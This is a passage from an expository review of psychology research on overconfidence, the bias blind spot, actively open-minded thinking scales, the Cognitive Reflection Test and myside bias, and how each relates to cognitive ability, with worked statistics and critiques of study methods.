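In Beautiful Minds, Stanovich gave a correlation of 0.25 to 0.35 between ability and avoiding overconfidence, a figure that comes from the CART. According to *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of the book about the test, the overconfidence subtest uses the same subtraction. It penalises only overconfidence, so someone who deliberately understated her confidence could get a perfect score.

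More able people are somewhat less overconfident, but they may not be any better at judging what they know. They get more answers right, which leaves them less room to be overconfident. Someone who gets 95 percent of the answers right can overestimate their accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, while someone who gets 60 percent right can overestimate it by up to 40.

This alone could produce a correlation of the size Stanovich reports. Suppose that ability correlates with accuracy at 0.4, that confidence is unrelated to either, and that people differ as much in confidence as in accuracy. Ability will then correlate with avoiding overconfidence at

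0.4 / √2 ≈ 0.28

although abler people are no better than anyone else at knowing when they are right. The assumption about confidence isn't far-fetched, since confidence and accuracy correlated at only 0.03 in the UK survey.

Luck makes the scores harder to interpret. A person who happens to get questions she can't answer will have lower accuracy and, for the same reason, a higher overconfidence score. This kind of regression to the mean accounts for some of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate themselves. Researchers still debate how much, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*.

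But differences in knowledge can't explain everything. In 2002, Knezevic, Stankov, Roberts and several colleagues gave 520 people many ability tests and found only a relatively small correlation between accuracy and overconfidence. Under the assumptions above, the correlation would have been −0.71. They suggested that people might differ in a more general trait related to how they monitor their own thinking.

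It is unclear how general a trait of overconfidence would be. In 1997, West and Stanovich compared people's overconfidence on a general knowledge test with their overconfidence at sliding pennies into a target zone, and found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.24. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, used a task in which people rated their confidence after each of a series of images. Scores on this task were more stable on retesting than those from older measures, and they predicted conspiracy beliefs and how well people judged news headlines.

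Intelligence does seem to help with at least one important forecast. PsyPost's *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* describes a study by Dawson in which people with higher IQs had more realistic expectations of how long they would live. Genetic differences associated with IQ also predicted accuracy, which supports the idea that intelligence is a cause. But more intelligent people may be more accurate because they know more about what shortens lives.

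Stanovich's group treats overconfidence mainly as miserly processing. A person who settles on an answer thinks of reasons it is right and doesn't look for ways it could be wrong, which is a form of focal bias. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident when they had to consider reasons against their answers. A disposition to fit opinions to the evidence should help too, and Stanovich and Toplak found that people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking were less overconfident. A modest correlation between overconfidence and intelligence fits this account, because people who are asked to rate their confidence aren't told to look for reasons against their answer.

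Overconfidence also depends on how well people detect their own errors. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found that people could generally tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but did so less well on problems like the bat and ball than on general knowledge questions. The model would predict this, because someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia usually knows that she doesn't, while the wrong answer to the bat and ball problem, "10 cents", comes to mind easily and feels right.

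### The bias blind spot

People also tend to think they are less biased than others. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. In a typical study, people read a short description of a bias and then rate how much they show it themselves and how much the average person does. The blind spot is the second rating minus the first. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who gives herself a 3 and the average person a 5 has a blind spot of 2.

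A person who considers herself less biased than average may be right, since some people are. But a group's average bias can't be lower than itself, so if the members rate themselves, on average, as less biased than the group's average member, at least some of them are mistaken.

The early studies mostly concerned social biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich asked about biases from the heuristics-and-biases tradition, including outcome bias, base-rate neglect and anchoring. Participants rated themselves as less prone to each bias than others. Those with higher SAT scores had blind spots as large as everyone else's, if anything slightly larger. The same was true of people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, enjoyed effortful thought more or scored higher on actively open-minded thinking.

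The researchers also tested participants on some of the biases. People who had a smaller blind spot about a bias such as anchoring were generally no better at avoiding it.

In Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, Stanovich summed up the result conservatively, saying that cognitive ability provides "no inoculation at all" against the blind spot. He added that this had been shown only in a university sample with a narrow range of ability. Popular coverage went further. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, criticises a piece by Jonah Lehrer for reporting that smart people are more susceptible to cognitive biases. The 2012 paper stated twice that most biases become weaker as ability rises. It found that the blind spot, the belief that others are more biased than oneself, was slightly larger among people of higher ability.

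### Whether abler people are right about themselves

The 2012 result has two obvious explanations. People with higher cognitive ability may have noticed that they do better on most mental tasks and wrongly assumed that this makes them immune to bias. Or they may be partly right, because cognitive ability helps people avoid many biases, including belief bias.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested the second reading in two experiments with more than a thousand Canadians and Americans. They gave participants a short ability test instead of using self-reported SAT scores. In the first experiment, participants rated the average respondent at 4.73 out of 7 for bias and themselves at 4.20. Ability correlated with the size of the blind spot at 0.20 in both experiments, so the two shared only 4 percent of their variance.

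In the second experiment, participants also did tasks that measured six of the biases. More able participants were less prone to three of them: anchoring, outcome bias and belief bias. If this was why they had larger blind spots, differences in actual bias should have accounted for the link between ability and the blind spot. Mandel and colleagues found no evidence that they did, and rejected the idea that people with large blind spots are simply less biased. However, each participant saw only one version of each task, so the researchers estimated individual bias by comparing a person's answer with the average answer to the other version. These estimates were rough, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

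The first reading, a false belief in one's own immunity, could explain the results of the first experiment but not the second. When the researchers looked at the two ratings separately, abler people in the first experiment rated themselves as less biased (a correlation of −0.17) but rated others about the same as everyone else did. In the second experiment, they rated themselves no differently but rated others as more biased (0.20).

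Mandel and colleagues favour a different explanation, that much of the blind spot comes from how researchers ask the question. The description of each bias tells participants that people in general show it. Participants who then give the average person a high rating may just be repeating the description, which gives them no information about themselves in particular. In the first experiment, 74 percent of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, but only 50 percent gave themselves one. Pronin and her colleagues had also found that people rated a parent as about as biased as themselves, and only the average American as more biased. This explanation predicts that result, although people may also be too generous to their parents.

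Subrahmanya Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the original blind spot results in 2021 in a series of preregistered experiments. The link between the blind spot and ability is less certain. When Irene Scopelliti and colleagues studied social biases in 2015, they found that blind spots were unrelated to verbal SAT scores and slightly smaller among people with higher maths scores.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler proposed in 2007 that people judge others' bias by their behaviour but look for their own by introspection, and find none because most biases leave no trace in conscious thought. This would fit Stanovich's model well, since people who see only one wording of a choice have no way to notice a framing effect. But in the second experiment by Mandel and colleagues, people said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection even when judging themselves, and how much they favoured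 introspection for themselves explained only about 1 percent of the variation in blind spots.

The model can explain why ability fails to reduce the blind spot, but not why ability should increase it. The results for open-minded thinking are harder to explain. People who look for evidence against their own views ought to be more aware of their biases, yet they had slightly larger blind spots in both of the 2022 experiments. The questionnaire may partly explain this. Stanovich and Toplak admit that some of its items almost invite the bias blind spot, because it is easy to agree that beliefs should change with the evidence while thinking of a belief one wouldn't mind changing. People with a flattering view of their own thinking could then score high on both open-mindedness and the blind spot.

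People do sometimes recognise their own biases, though. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people knowingly favour some beliefs for moral reasons, and feel justified in holding them even when they think they lack the evidence. For example, a woman might believe out of loyalty that her friend is innocent, and readily admit that a stranger would see the case differently.

### Arguing for one's convictions

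People also overestimate how well they can defend their opinions. Fisher and Keil (2014), in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, asked American adults to rate from 1 to 7 how well they could justify their positions on 20 controversial topics. They then wrote the best arguments they could on four topics, such as capital punishment and the existence of God, and rated themselves again. Among the 95 people in the analysis, the average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72.

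Even after writing out their arguments, people rated them too highly. Independent readers gave 36 of the arguments an average rating of 3.31, compared with 4.03 from the writers.

The more strongly people cared about the topics, the better they thought they could argue (the correlation was 0.45 before they wrote and 0.38 afterwards). Yet the independent readers did not rate the arguments of people who cared more as significantly better (the correlation was 0.12). With only 36 arguments, a correlation had to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a real but modest advantage. *Metacognition in argument generation* (2018) reports three further experiments in which emotional investment substantially increased overestimation, and rules out the topics' complexity and familiarity as explanations.

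Fisher and Keil tried several ways of making people more realistic about themselves. To make some participants more reflective, they had them first write about a time when their intuition had misled them or careful reasoning had served them well, but this made no difference. Writing arguments for the opposing side was more effective. Afterwards, the correlation between caring about the topics and the first self-rating was only a nonsignificant 0.16. People still overestimated themselves, though, as their ratings fell from 4.20 to 3.47 once they had argued for their own side.

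These results fit focal bias. People who consider only their own case overlook its weaknesses, and encouraging them to reflect doesn't help unless it gets them to consider the other side. But the model explains errors by how people process a problem and what they know, so it doesn't predict that caring about a topic will inflate people's opinion of their arguments. The experiments didn't measure cognitive ability, so they can't show whether intelligent people judge their own arguments any better.

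Explaining how something works seems to test understanding better than giving reasons for an opinion. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, asked people to explain in detail how certain policies would work. Most people know less about such policies than they think, and trying to explain them led participants to judge their understanding more realistically and moderate their attitudes. Listing reasons for their preferences had neither effect. Fisher and Keil's participants did lower their ratings after arguing, and the two researchers suggest that the topics explain the difference. The earlier study used technical policies, such as a trading system for carbon emissions, while theirs used familiar moral and political questions with no mechanism to explain.

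## Measuring the reflective mind: open-minded thinking and cognitive reflection

Researchers have two main ways to measure the reflective mind separately from the errors it is meant to explain. They can use questionnaires to ask people how they think, or set problems with a tempting wrong answer and see who stops to check. But people may flatter themselves on questionnaires, and those who solve the problems may just be good at that kind of problem.

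### The actively open-minded thinking scale

Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, introduced the idea of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in 1985 as a set of standards for good thinking, such as looking for evidence against one's own view. Baron and Streicher (2021) write in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* that AOT questionnaires measure how far people endorse these standards. People can sincerely endorse the standards without following them.

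Stanovich and West published the first widely used AOT scale in 1997. It included items about reflection, such as "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions" (disagreeing raises the score). They also took items from existing scales of dogmatism and openness. In 1999, Stanovich's group added nine items about how tightly people hold on to their beliefs, and by 2007 the scale had 41 items.

For the CART, they cut it to 30 items. They dropped the items on dogmatism, which is related to closed-mindedness but distinct from it, and some items on openness that rewarded particular political or religious views. One of these asked whether people should look to religious authorities for moral guidance. A secular person can easily say no but rely just as heavily on a university bioethicist for that guidance.

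The version that Stanovich and Toplak recommended in 2023 has 13 items. People rate each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), with no neutral option. Someone who gives a 5 to "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions" gets 5 points. If she gives a 4 to "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", she gets 7 − 4, or 3 points, because agreeing with that item is the closed-minded answer. Total scores can range from 13 to 78.

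The CART includes the AOT scale only as a supplement to its 20 subtests, not as a measure of rationality in itself. A right answer to a probability problem is always better than a wrong one, but more reflection isn't always better, because someone who reconsidered every decision would never act.

### What the scale predicts

Scores on the 30-item scale correlated with all 20 CART subtests. For 17 of them, the scale still improved prediction after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Its correlation with superstitious thinking was −0.44 among university students and −0.59 in an online sample, or 19 and 35 percent of shared variance. In later online samples, the correlation was between −0.39 and −0.53.

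Stanovich and Toplak conjecture that the scale predicts so much because it measures how readily people engage in cognitive decoupling. Many of its items require a person to set an opinion aside and imagine how new information would affect it, and bias problems require something similar.

A simpler explanation is that more able people do better on the problems and also give more open-minded answers. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to actively open-minded thinking?*, found a correlation of 0.43 between IQ and self-reported open-mindedness among 670 people. Controlling for ability fully accounts for this only if the ability test is perfect.

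Suppose that open-mindedness has no effect at all on some bias. True ability correlates at 0.5 with both the questionnaire and the bias task, and the ability test correlates at 0.8 with true ability. The test will then correlate with each of the other two measures at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and those two will correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. After researchers control for the ability test, the correlation between the questionnaire and the bias task is still

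(0.25 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.11

In a study of 700 people, a small improvement over an ability test would be statistically significant even if it arose only because the test measures ability imperfectly. Such an improvement is therefore weak evidence of a separate disposition. But imperfect ability tests are very unlikely to explain a correlation as strong as −0.59.

### The word "belief"

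Stanovich and Toplak found a flaw in their scale after reading other researchers' results. In several studies, those researchers had reported correlations of −0.5 to −0.7 between AOT and religiosity, while Stanovich and Toplak had consistently found correlations of −0.25 to −0.40. The other researchers had used short scales of seven or eight items, at least half of which were about whether people should revise their beliefs. Such items made up only 24 to 30 percent of Stanovich's longer scales.

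The items don't specify a belief. A secular person who reads "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence" may think of something trivial, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, and readily agree. A religious person is more likely to think of her belief in God. She may be just as willing to change her mind about deli counters, but she scores lower. Stanovich and Toplak doubt that secular people would agree so readily if the item were about their vote against Donald Trump.

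Stanovich and Toplak confirmed in an experiment that the word "belief" inflated the correlation with religiosity. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, found that replacing "belief" with "opinion" reduced the correlation from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak now put it between −0.20 and −0.30. They suggest that they missed the problem for years because everyone who wrote the items was secular.

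The flaw affects conclusions about religion much more than conclusions about reasoning. In the CART data, items that weren't about revising beliefs predicted superstition and conspiracy belief just as well as items that were.

### Open-mindedness and liberal politics

Liberals also tend to score higher on AOT scales, which raises the question of whether the scales just measure liberalism. *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 study of 682 American adults in which Stanovich and Toplak addressed this question. Open-mindedness and liberalism correlated at 0.356. The table shows how each was related to other attitudes in the study.

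| Attitude or belief | Liberalism | Actively open-minded thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | −0.594 | −0.474 |
| Left-wing authoritarianism | 0.316 | −0.195 |
| Paranormal beliefs | −0.076 | −0.381 |
| Paranoia | −0.053 | −0.336 |
| Trump's campaign staged the 2024 attempt to assassinate him | 0.343 | −0.152 |
| Men secretly agree among themselves to keep women down | 0.230 | −0.189 |
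| American institutions pay women much less for exactly the same work | 0.393 | 0.011 |

If open-mindedness were the same thing as liberalism, it should have correlated positively with left-wing authoritarianism and with the last three beliefs. Those three come from a set of nine doubtful or exaggerated claims that the researchers chose to appeal to liberals. Liberals were more likely to accept each of them. Open-minded people were significantly more likely to reject five, and open-mindedness scores made no significant difference to whether people accepted the other four. Stanovich told Dolan that actively open-minded thinking "comprises the 'good' part of liberalism".

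The study included no matching set of claims chosen to appeal to conservatives. Stanovich and Toplak reasoned that results from such claims would be harder to interpret, because open-minded people might reject them either for poor evidence or because they themselves tend to be liberal. Omitting the claims makes sense for separating open-mindedness from political leaning, but it means the study didn't test how well open-mindedness protects conservatives against claims that favor their own side.

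Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read. Agreement counts as closed-minded on eight of the 13 AOT items, so these people would get lower AOT scores and higher scores for doubtful beliefs. This could explain part of the negative correlations. According to Dolan, the researchers still plan to investigate whether the benefits of open-mindedness are a by-product of intelligence.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

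With a task, researchers don't have to rely on what people say about themselves. In *Cognitive reflection and decision making*, Frederick (2005) introduced a three-question test of "the ability or disposition" to resist giving the first answer that comes to mind. The best-known question is the bat-and-ball problem. In another, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people have to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to say how long it took to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, not 24.

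In 2011, Toplak, West and Stanovich gave Frederick's three-question test to 346 students, along with 15 bias problems and five logic problems. The students got an average of 0.7 of Frederick's questions right, and 56 percent got none. Scores on his test correlated at 0.49 with combined performance on the other problems, compared with 0.41 for an intelligence test made up of vocabulary and pattern puzzles.

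The intelligence test accounted for about 17 percent of the differences in combined performance. Tests of working memory and mental control accounted for another 6 percent, and questionnaires, including the 41-item AOT scale, for another 2 percent. The Cognitive Reflection Test then accounted for a further 11 percent.

Toplak and her colleagues concluded that Frederick's test measures miserly processing directly, while people are trying to find the right answer. But his questions all involve numbers, as do many of the bias problems, and the study included no proper test of mathematics. Some of that 11 percent could therefore reflect skill with numbers.

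### Is it a maths test?

Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, pointed out that people need some numerical skill to notice that a tempting answer is wrong, because they have to add up the prices of the bat and the ball. They tried to separate reflection from calculation. In their first study, calculation and numeracy (skill with numbers) helped predict people's decisions, but reflection did not improve the prediction.

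Other researchers have compared the test with ordinary maths problems, which have no tempting wrong answer. If resisting temptation is what matters, Frederick's questions should be better at predicting biases. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, gave 506 students in Zagreb ten questions of his type and four from the Berlin Numeracy Test. One of the four asks how many times, on average, a five-sided die will show an odd number in 50 throws. (The answer is 30.)

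After the researchers allowed for measurement noise, the numeracy test and the reflection questions correlated at 0.93, and a model with one underlying trait fitted the data as well as a model with two. The numeracy test better predicted three of the five biases they measured, while the reflection questions better predicted only one. These results agreed with an earlier comparison in Attali and Bar-Hillel's *The false allure of fast lures* (2020).

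Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić still think disposition matters. In their view, careful people do better on any problem where taking more time improves accuracy, whether or not the problem has a tempting wrong answer. If they are right, a maths test partly measures carefulness, and researchers who control for numeracy also remove some of the variation in disposition that they want to measure.

In *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022) combined the results of many studies and found that intelligence and numerical ability accounted for 69 percent of the variance in cognitive reflection. They found no evidence of a separate reflection factor.

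To measure cognitive reflection without maths, Miroslav Sirota and colleagues devised a verbal test with questions like this: if a runner overtakes the person in second place, what place is she in now? The tempting answer is first, but she is second. Sobkow, Olszewska and Sirota, in *The Factor Structure of Cognitive Reflection, Numeracy, and Fluid intelligence*, gave 583 Polish adults a version of this test along with Frederick-style questions, the Berlin test and pattern puzzles. The Frederick-style questions grouped with the Berlin test, while the verbal questions formed a separate factor.

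Sobkow and colleagues match their factors to Stanovich's model, with the verbal test measuring detection and override, numeracy measuring mindware, and pattern puzzles measuring capacity. The verbal test predicted belief bias and denominator neglect less well than the numerical questions did, which suggests that some of the original test's predictive power comes from numerical skill. The separate factor for the verbal test also conflicts with the meta-analysis, which found no such factor even for verbal questions, though Sobkow and colleagues note that the meta-analysis included very few studies of the verbal test.

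In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) recorded people thinking aloud as they took the verbal test. Most correct answers involved reflection, and most of the tempting wrong answers did not. Exceptions to this pattern made up 19 to 31 percent of answers, compared with 39 to 77 percent in an earlier study of the numerical test. However, people who recognised some of the questions did much better than those who recognised none.

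### A second chance

*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reports an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers on opposite sides of a dispute design together. The team included Frederick and Kahneman, as well as Attali and Bar-Hillel, who had argued that the Cognitive Reflection Test measured only mathematical ability. The team gave 4,407 people eight reflection questions and eight ordinary maths questions of similar difficulty.

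The maths questions better predicted other numerical skills, while the reflection questions better predicted how people answered trick questions without maths, what they chose when offered gambles or delayed rewards, and whether they believed in things like the paranormal.

The researchers then told people which questions they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score on the reflection questions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. On the second try, people no longer had to notice their own errors, but they still had to do the maths. If the test's predictions depended only on mathematical skill, the revised scores should have predicted everything at least as well as the original ones. They predicted numerical skill better, but they were worse at predicting answers to the trick questions and choices about gambles and delayed rewards, and no better or worse overall at predicting beliefs.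 This is good evidence that noticing an error is a different skill from correcting it.

Even so, people corrected only 1.2 of their 5.3 errors on average, or 23 percent. Failing to notice a mistake therefore doesn't fully explain most of their errors, unless many of them didn't bother to try again. Scores on the reflection and maths questions also still correlated at 0.88 after the researchers corrected for noise, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest claims rely heavily on such corrections.

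### How much self-report can show

Psychologists use both the AOT scale and the Cognitive Reflection Test to study the reflective mind, but scores on the two are only weakly related. Among the Zagreb students, they correlated at only 0.22, or 5 percent shared variance. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports that scores on the reflection test were unrelated to how diligent, perfectionist or prudent people said they were. Stanovich can accept this, since he thinks the reflective mind consists of many dispositions. But it means evidence about one measure doesn't automatically support conclusions drawn from the other.

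AOT scores predict how well people do on probability problems. A flattering self-image alone wouldn't predict that, so the scale clearly measures something more. It is harder to say what, because dispositions are hard to tell from mindware. A high score may partly show that someone has learned at university how good thinkers behave. The causation might also be reversed, with people coming to endorse the scale's standards because they have learned to reason well.

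Experiments in which researchers tell people to reason logically, or tell them which answers were wrong, are better evidence for the reflective mind than correlations with a questionnaire. The experiments change how much people have to notice for themselves without changing their ability, so they can separate the two in a way that correlations can't.

The AOT scale also fails to predict myside bias, although avoiding that bias is central to Baron's idea. Stanovich and Toplak accept that researchers can't learn how people treat evidence on a contested issue by asking them whether evidence is important. Researchers have to present people with evidence against a belief they hold and see how they respond.

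## Experiments on myside bias and cognitive ability

Psychologists have tested for myside bias by asking people to produce arguments, judge evidence, or say what they think about matters in which they have a stake. In the original experiments, published from 1985 onwards, people clearly favoured their own side, and the more intelligent did so about as much as everyone else. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed the results in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that intelligence tests don't measure the ability to avoid this bias, even indirectly.

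### How it differs from confirmation bias and belief bias

Myside bias is the tendency to favour an opinion one values. Confirmation bias is broader and covers any tendency to favour the hypothesis one is considering, whether or not one cares about it. An electrician who suspects a blown fuse and looks only for signs of one shows confirmation bias but not myside bias, because she has no personal attachment to that explanation.

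Stanovich and Toplak distinguish myside bias from belief bias, which also distorts how people judge arguments. They say belief bias concerns beliefs people can check, such as the belief that health care is the second largest item in the US federal budget. Myside bias concerns opinions such as the view that Americans spend too much on health care. Economic facts might strengthen or weaken that opinion, but they can't settle it.

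The same task can produce either myside bias or belief bias, depending on its content. In his Quillette essay *The Bias that Divides Us* (2020), Stanovich describes valid arguments that end "therefore, marijuana should be legal". Liberals find these easier to judge correctly than conservatives do, but conservatives find the task easier when the conclusion is that nobody has the right to end the life of a fetus. Stanovich counts this as myside bias, although an argument about roses or whales in the same format would test belief bias.

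Researchers can score belief bias against a correct answer. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a method that uses pairs of arguments. Logic and belief agree in one argument of each pair and conflict in the other. A person shows the bias if she gets the conflicting argument wrong and the other right. But there is no answer key for opinions about abortion, so researchers usually measure myside bias by comparing how people treat the two sides.

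### Producing arguments

Perkins, who also coined the term "mindware", did the first of these experiments. In a study published in 1985, he asked people to think through social and political questions and report all their thoughts. The participants ranged from first-year high school students to fourth-year graduate students, and also included adults who had left education. Perkins chose questions on which anyone could find plenty to say for both sides, and avoided the word "argument" because it might make people defensive. Participants still neglected the side they disagreed with. More intelligent people produced more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less closely related to the number of arguments they produced against their own position.

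Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*, reports further experiments from the 1980s. In one, 20 high-school students gave an average of 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. Scores on a short IQ test correlated at 0.53 with the number of arguments for their own side and at −0.18 with the number for the other. Among 99 college, graduate and law students, the correlations were 0.37 and −0.08. In a third group, of 36 high-school students, IQ scores did not correlate significantly with either number, and Perkins had no explanation for this.

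Perkins concluded that more intelligent people were, if anything, somewhat more biased, though this depends partly on how one scores bias. Suppose a less able student gives three arguments for her side and one against it, and a more able student gives six and two. If we subtract, the more able student looks twice as biased (4 compared with 2), but both students devoted three quarters of their arguments to their own side. If the more able student instead gives six and one, which is closer to what Perkins found, she is more biased on either measure. However, students gave only about one argument on average against their own view, which left little variation for intelligence to predict.

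Toplak and Stanovich (2003) asked university students to write arguments for and against proposals such as letting people sell their organs or making students pay the full cost of their education ($12,000 a year, when they were paying about $3,500). Students wrote more arguments for the side they favoured, and the size of this imbalance was unrelated to their cognitive ability.

Counting arguments doesn't measure their quality, so Sá, Kelley, Ho and Stanovich (2005) asked people to explain a social problem, such as why criminals reoffend, and then to give evidence for and against their own theory. They classified the evidence by the quality of its causal reasoning. People of high and low intelligence gave very similar mixtures of good and bad evidence.

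### Judging evidence and arguments

The psychologist Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues asked people to criticize descriptions of flawed experiments, some of which supported their opinions and some of which contradicted them. If a researcher compared a dozen Catholic parents with a dozen Baptist parents and concluded that Baptists are better at raising children, a Catholic reader would probably notice that the samples are tiny. She might be slower to notice if the researcher had concluded that Catholics are better.

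People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of experiments, whether the results were welcome or unwelcome. But they were harsher on unwelcome results than on welcome ones, by as much as everyone else was. For example, if an abler reader scores 7 out of 10 for criticising an unwelcome study and 5 for a welcome one, and a less able reader scores 4 and 2, the abler reader has reasoned better both times, but the gap is 2 points for each reader. Similarly, researchers who compared teenagers with young adults found that the young adults were better at applying the law of large numbers but no less biased.

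Stanovich and West published three experiments in 2008 in which more than 1,200 participants judged arguments. According to *Myside bias*, a summary of the test, students first said how far they agreed that abortion should be legal, in a questionnaire that also covered other topics. They then graded four paragraphs, which the experimenters presented as the reasoning of other students. One paragraph contained four arguments against abortion, one contained four arguments for abortion rights, and two contained two arguments for each side. Experts had judged the arguments to be about equally strong.

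The researchers converted the grades to numbers and calculated each student's myside bias score by subtracting the grade for the opposing paragraph from the grade for the paragraph on the student's own side. An opponent of abortion who gave the paragraph against abortion a 5 and the paragraph for it a 3 would score 2. Students showed a strong myside bias, and those with higher cognitive ability showed as much of it as others. Another set of paragraphs, about lowering the drinking age, produced similar results.

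Students also preferred one-sided paragraphs to balanced ones, and higher cognitive ability didn't reduce this preference either. The strength and content of a student's opinion did predict the size of their myside bias.

### Natural myside bias

In these experiments, people knew they were judging or producing arguments. Stanovich and West (2007, 2008) also looked for what they called natural myside bias, which appears when people say whether they agree with a statement that bears on their own situation. Students who smoked were less likely than other students to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Students who drank more were less likely to acknowledge the health risks of alcohol, and more religious students were more likely to think that religion makes people honest. People who had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 were more likely than John Kerry's voters to say that invading Iraq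 had made Americans safer from terrorists.

The researchers measured the bias as a gap between groups, such as smokers and non-smokers, and compared the size of that gap among students of higher and lower cognitive ability. They found a myside bias on 15 issues, and it was not smaller in the higher-ability group on any of them.

That result is oddly one-sided if ability makes no difference, because chance alone should have made the gap slightly smaller in the abler group on about half of the issues. Stanovich and West probably mean that none of the gaps was smaller by a statistically significant amount. If they mean that none was smaller at all, the result suggests that ability slightly increases the bias.

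### The German car and the Ford Explorer

Stanovich and West included the best-known of these experiments in their 2008 article on thinking biases. They told one group of American students that, according to the US Department of Transportation, a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. The students then said whether the United States should ban the car's sale and whether it should be allowed on American streets. Another group read that the dangerous car was the Ford Explorer, an American vehicle, and that Germany was considering a ban. Stanovich explained in Scientific American that the real figures were those of the Ford Explorer.

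| | German car in the United States | Ford Explorer in Germany | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% | 27.0 points |
| Would keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% | 34.5 points |

Students with above-median ability showed as large a gap as those below the median.

The experiment has the advantage that each student saw only one version and had no reason to suspect that nationality was being tested. But the versions differ in more than nationality, because only the American car is named. Many American students will have ridden in a Ford Explorer, or know a family that owns one, and could picture what a ban would mean. Some may also have felt that it wasn't their business to tell Germany what to ban. Naming both cars would remove the first problem. Asking German students the same questions would help with the second, since patriotic bias should make them more lenient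 towards the German car even though the United States was the country considering a ban on it.

### Why ability might not help

Stanovich, West and Toplak attribute these results to a difference in instructions. On belief bias tasks, experimenters tell people to set their beliefs aside, and people with higher cognitive ability do this better. The students who graded paragraphs about abortion received no such instruction, so greater skill at decoupling could help them only if they thought to set their opinions aside themselves.

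The 1998 results fit this explanation. Stanovich and West asked students to judge arguments separately from their own opinions, and those with higher SAT scores did better. That task also differed from the later ones in other ways, so the instructions may only partly explain the result.

Experiments by Perkins also suggest that people can think of many more arguments for the other side than they normally do. After the 20 high-school students had given their first arguments, an interviewer pressed each of them for more, using general prompts that gave no hints about the topic. The students produced an average of 4.9 more arguments for the other side, raising its share of all their arguments from about 16 percent to 45 percent. The correlation between IQ and arguments for the other side rose from −0.18 to 0.40. Stanovich's explanation predicts this rise, although neither correlation was statistically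 significant in such a small group.

Simply asking for reasons on both sides had a smaller effect. When Perkins asked another 20 students to give as many as they could, the average number for the other side rose from 0.8 to 2.0.

Before they began, the students in the interviews had listed their own rules for thinking well about important decisions. Five of the 20 mentioned considering pros and cons. Yet students who listed more rules tended to give a smaller share of their initial arguments to the other side (r = −0.44). This resembles the failures of detection in Stanovich's model. Perkins suggests that the students may instead have thought of their rules as being for decisions and not connected them with questions about what is true.

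Practice seems to help more than general education. Perkins and his colleagues taught a four-week course that included exercises in finding reasons against one's own position, and the average number of arguments for the other side rose from 1.2 to 2.3. Two classes with different average IQs improved about equally. High-school debaters didn't improve over two semesters, even though their teachers stressed both sides of each case. First-year law students didn't improve significantly either.

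Toplak and Stanovich's results are harder to explain by a lack of instructions, because they did ask students to argue both for and against each proposal. Stanovich, West and Toplak reply that nobody told the students to put their opinions aside or warned them that an imbalance would count as bias. This describes the task fairly, but it makes the explanation difficult to refute, since any cue can be called too weak. A better test would be to give everyone the same paragraphs about abortion, warn half the participants to ignore their own views, and see whether ability reduces the bias only in that half.

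### Students, median splits and difference scores

Almost all of these participants were students, so the usual objection about a narrow range of ability applies here too. The 2013 review replies that several of the correlations were zero, which is surprising even among university students. Stanovich and West still limit their claim to university samples.

Dividing students at the median also wastes information, because it treats a student just above the middle as equal to the best in the sample. If scores follow a bell curve, this reduces a correlation to about 80 percent of its real size, so 0.20 becomes 0.16. This loss matters little in a large study of individual scores, but more in the car experiment and the studies of natural myside bias, where researchers have to compare gaps between groups and the estimates are already imprecise.

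The abortion experiments have a different problem. A test's reliability is the proportion of the variation in its scores that isn't random noise, and subtracting one score from another can lower it a great deal. Subtraction removes what the two scores have in common, such as a student's general generosity as a grader, but the noise in both remains. If the two grades vary equally,

reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the grades − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

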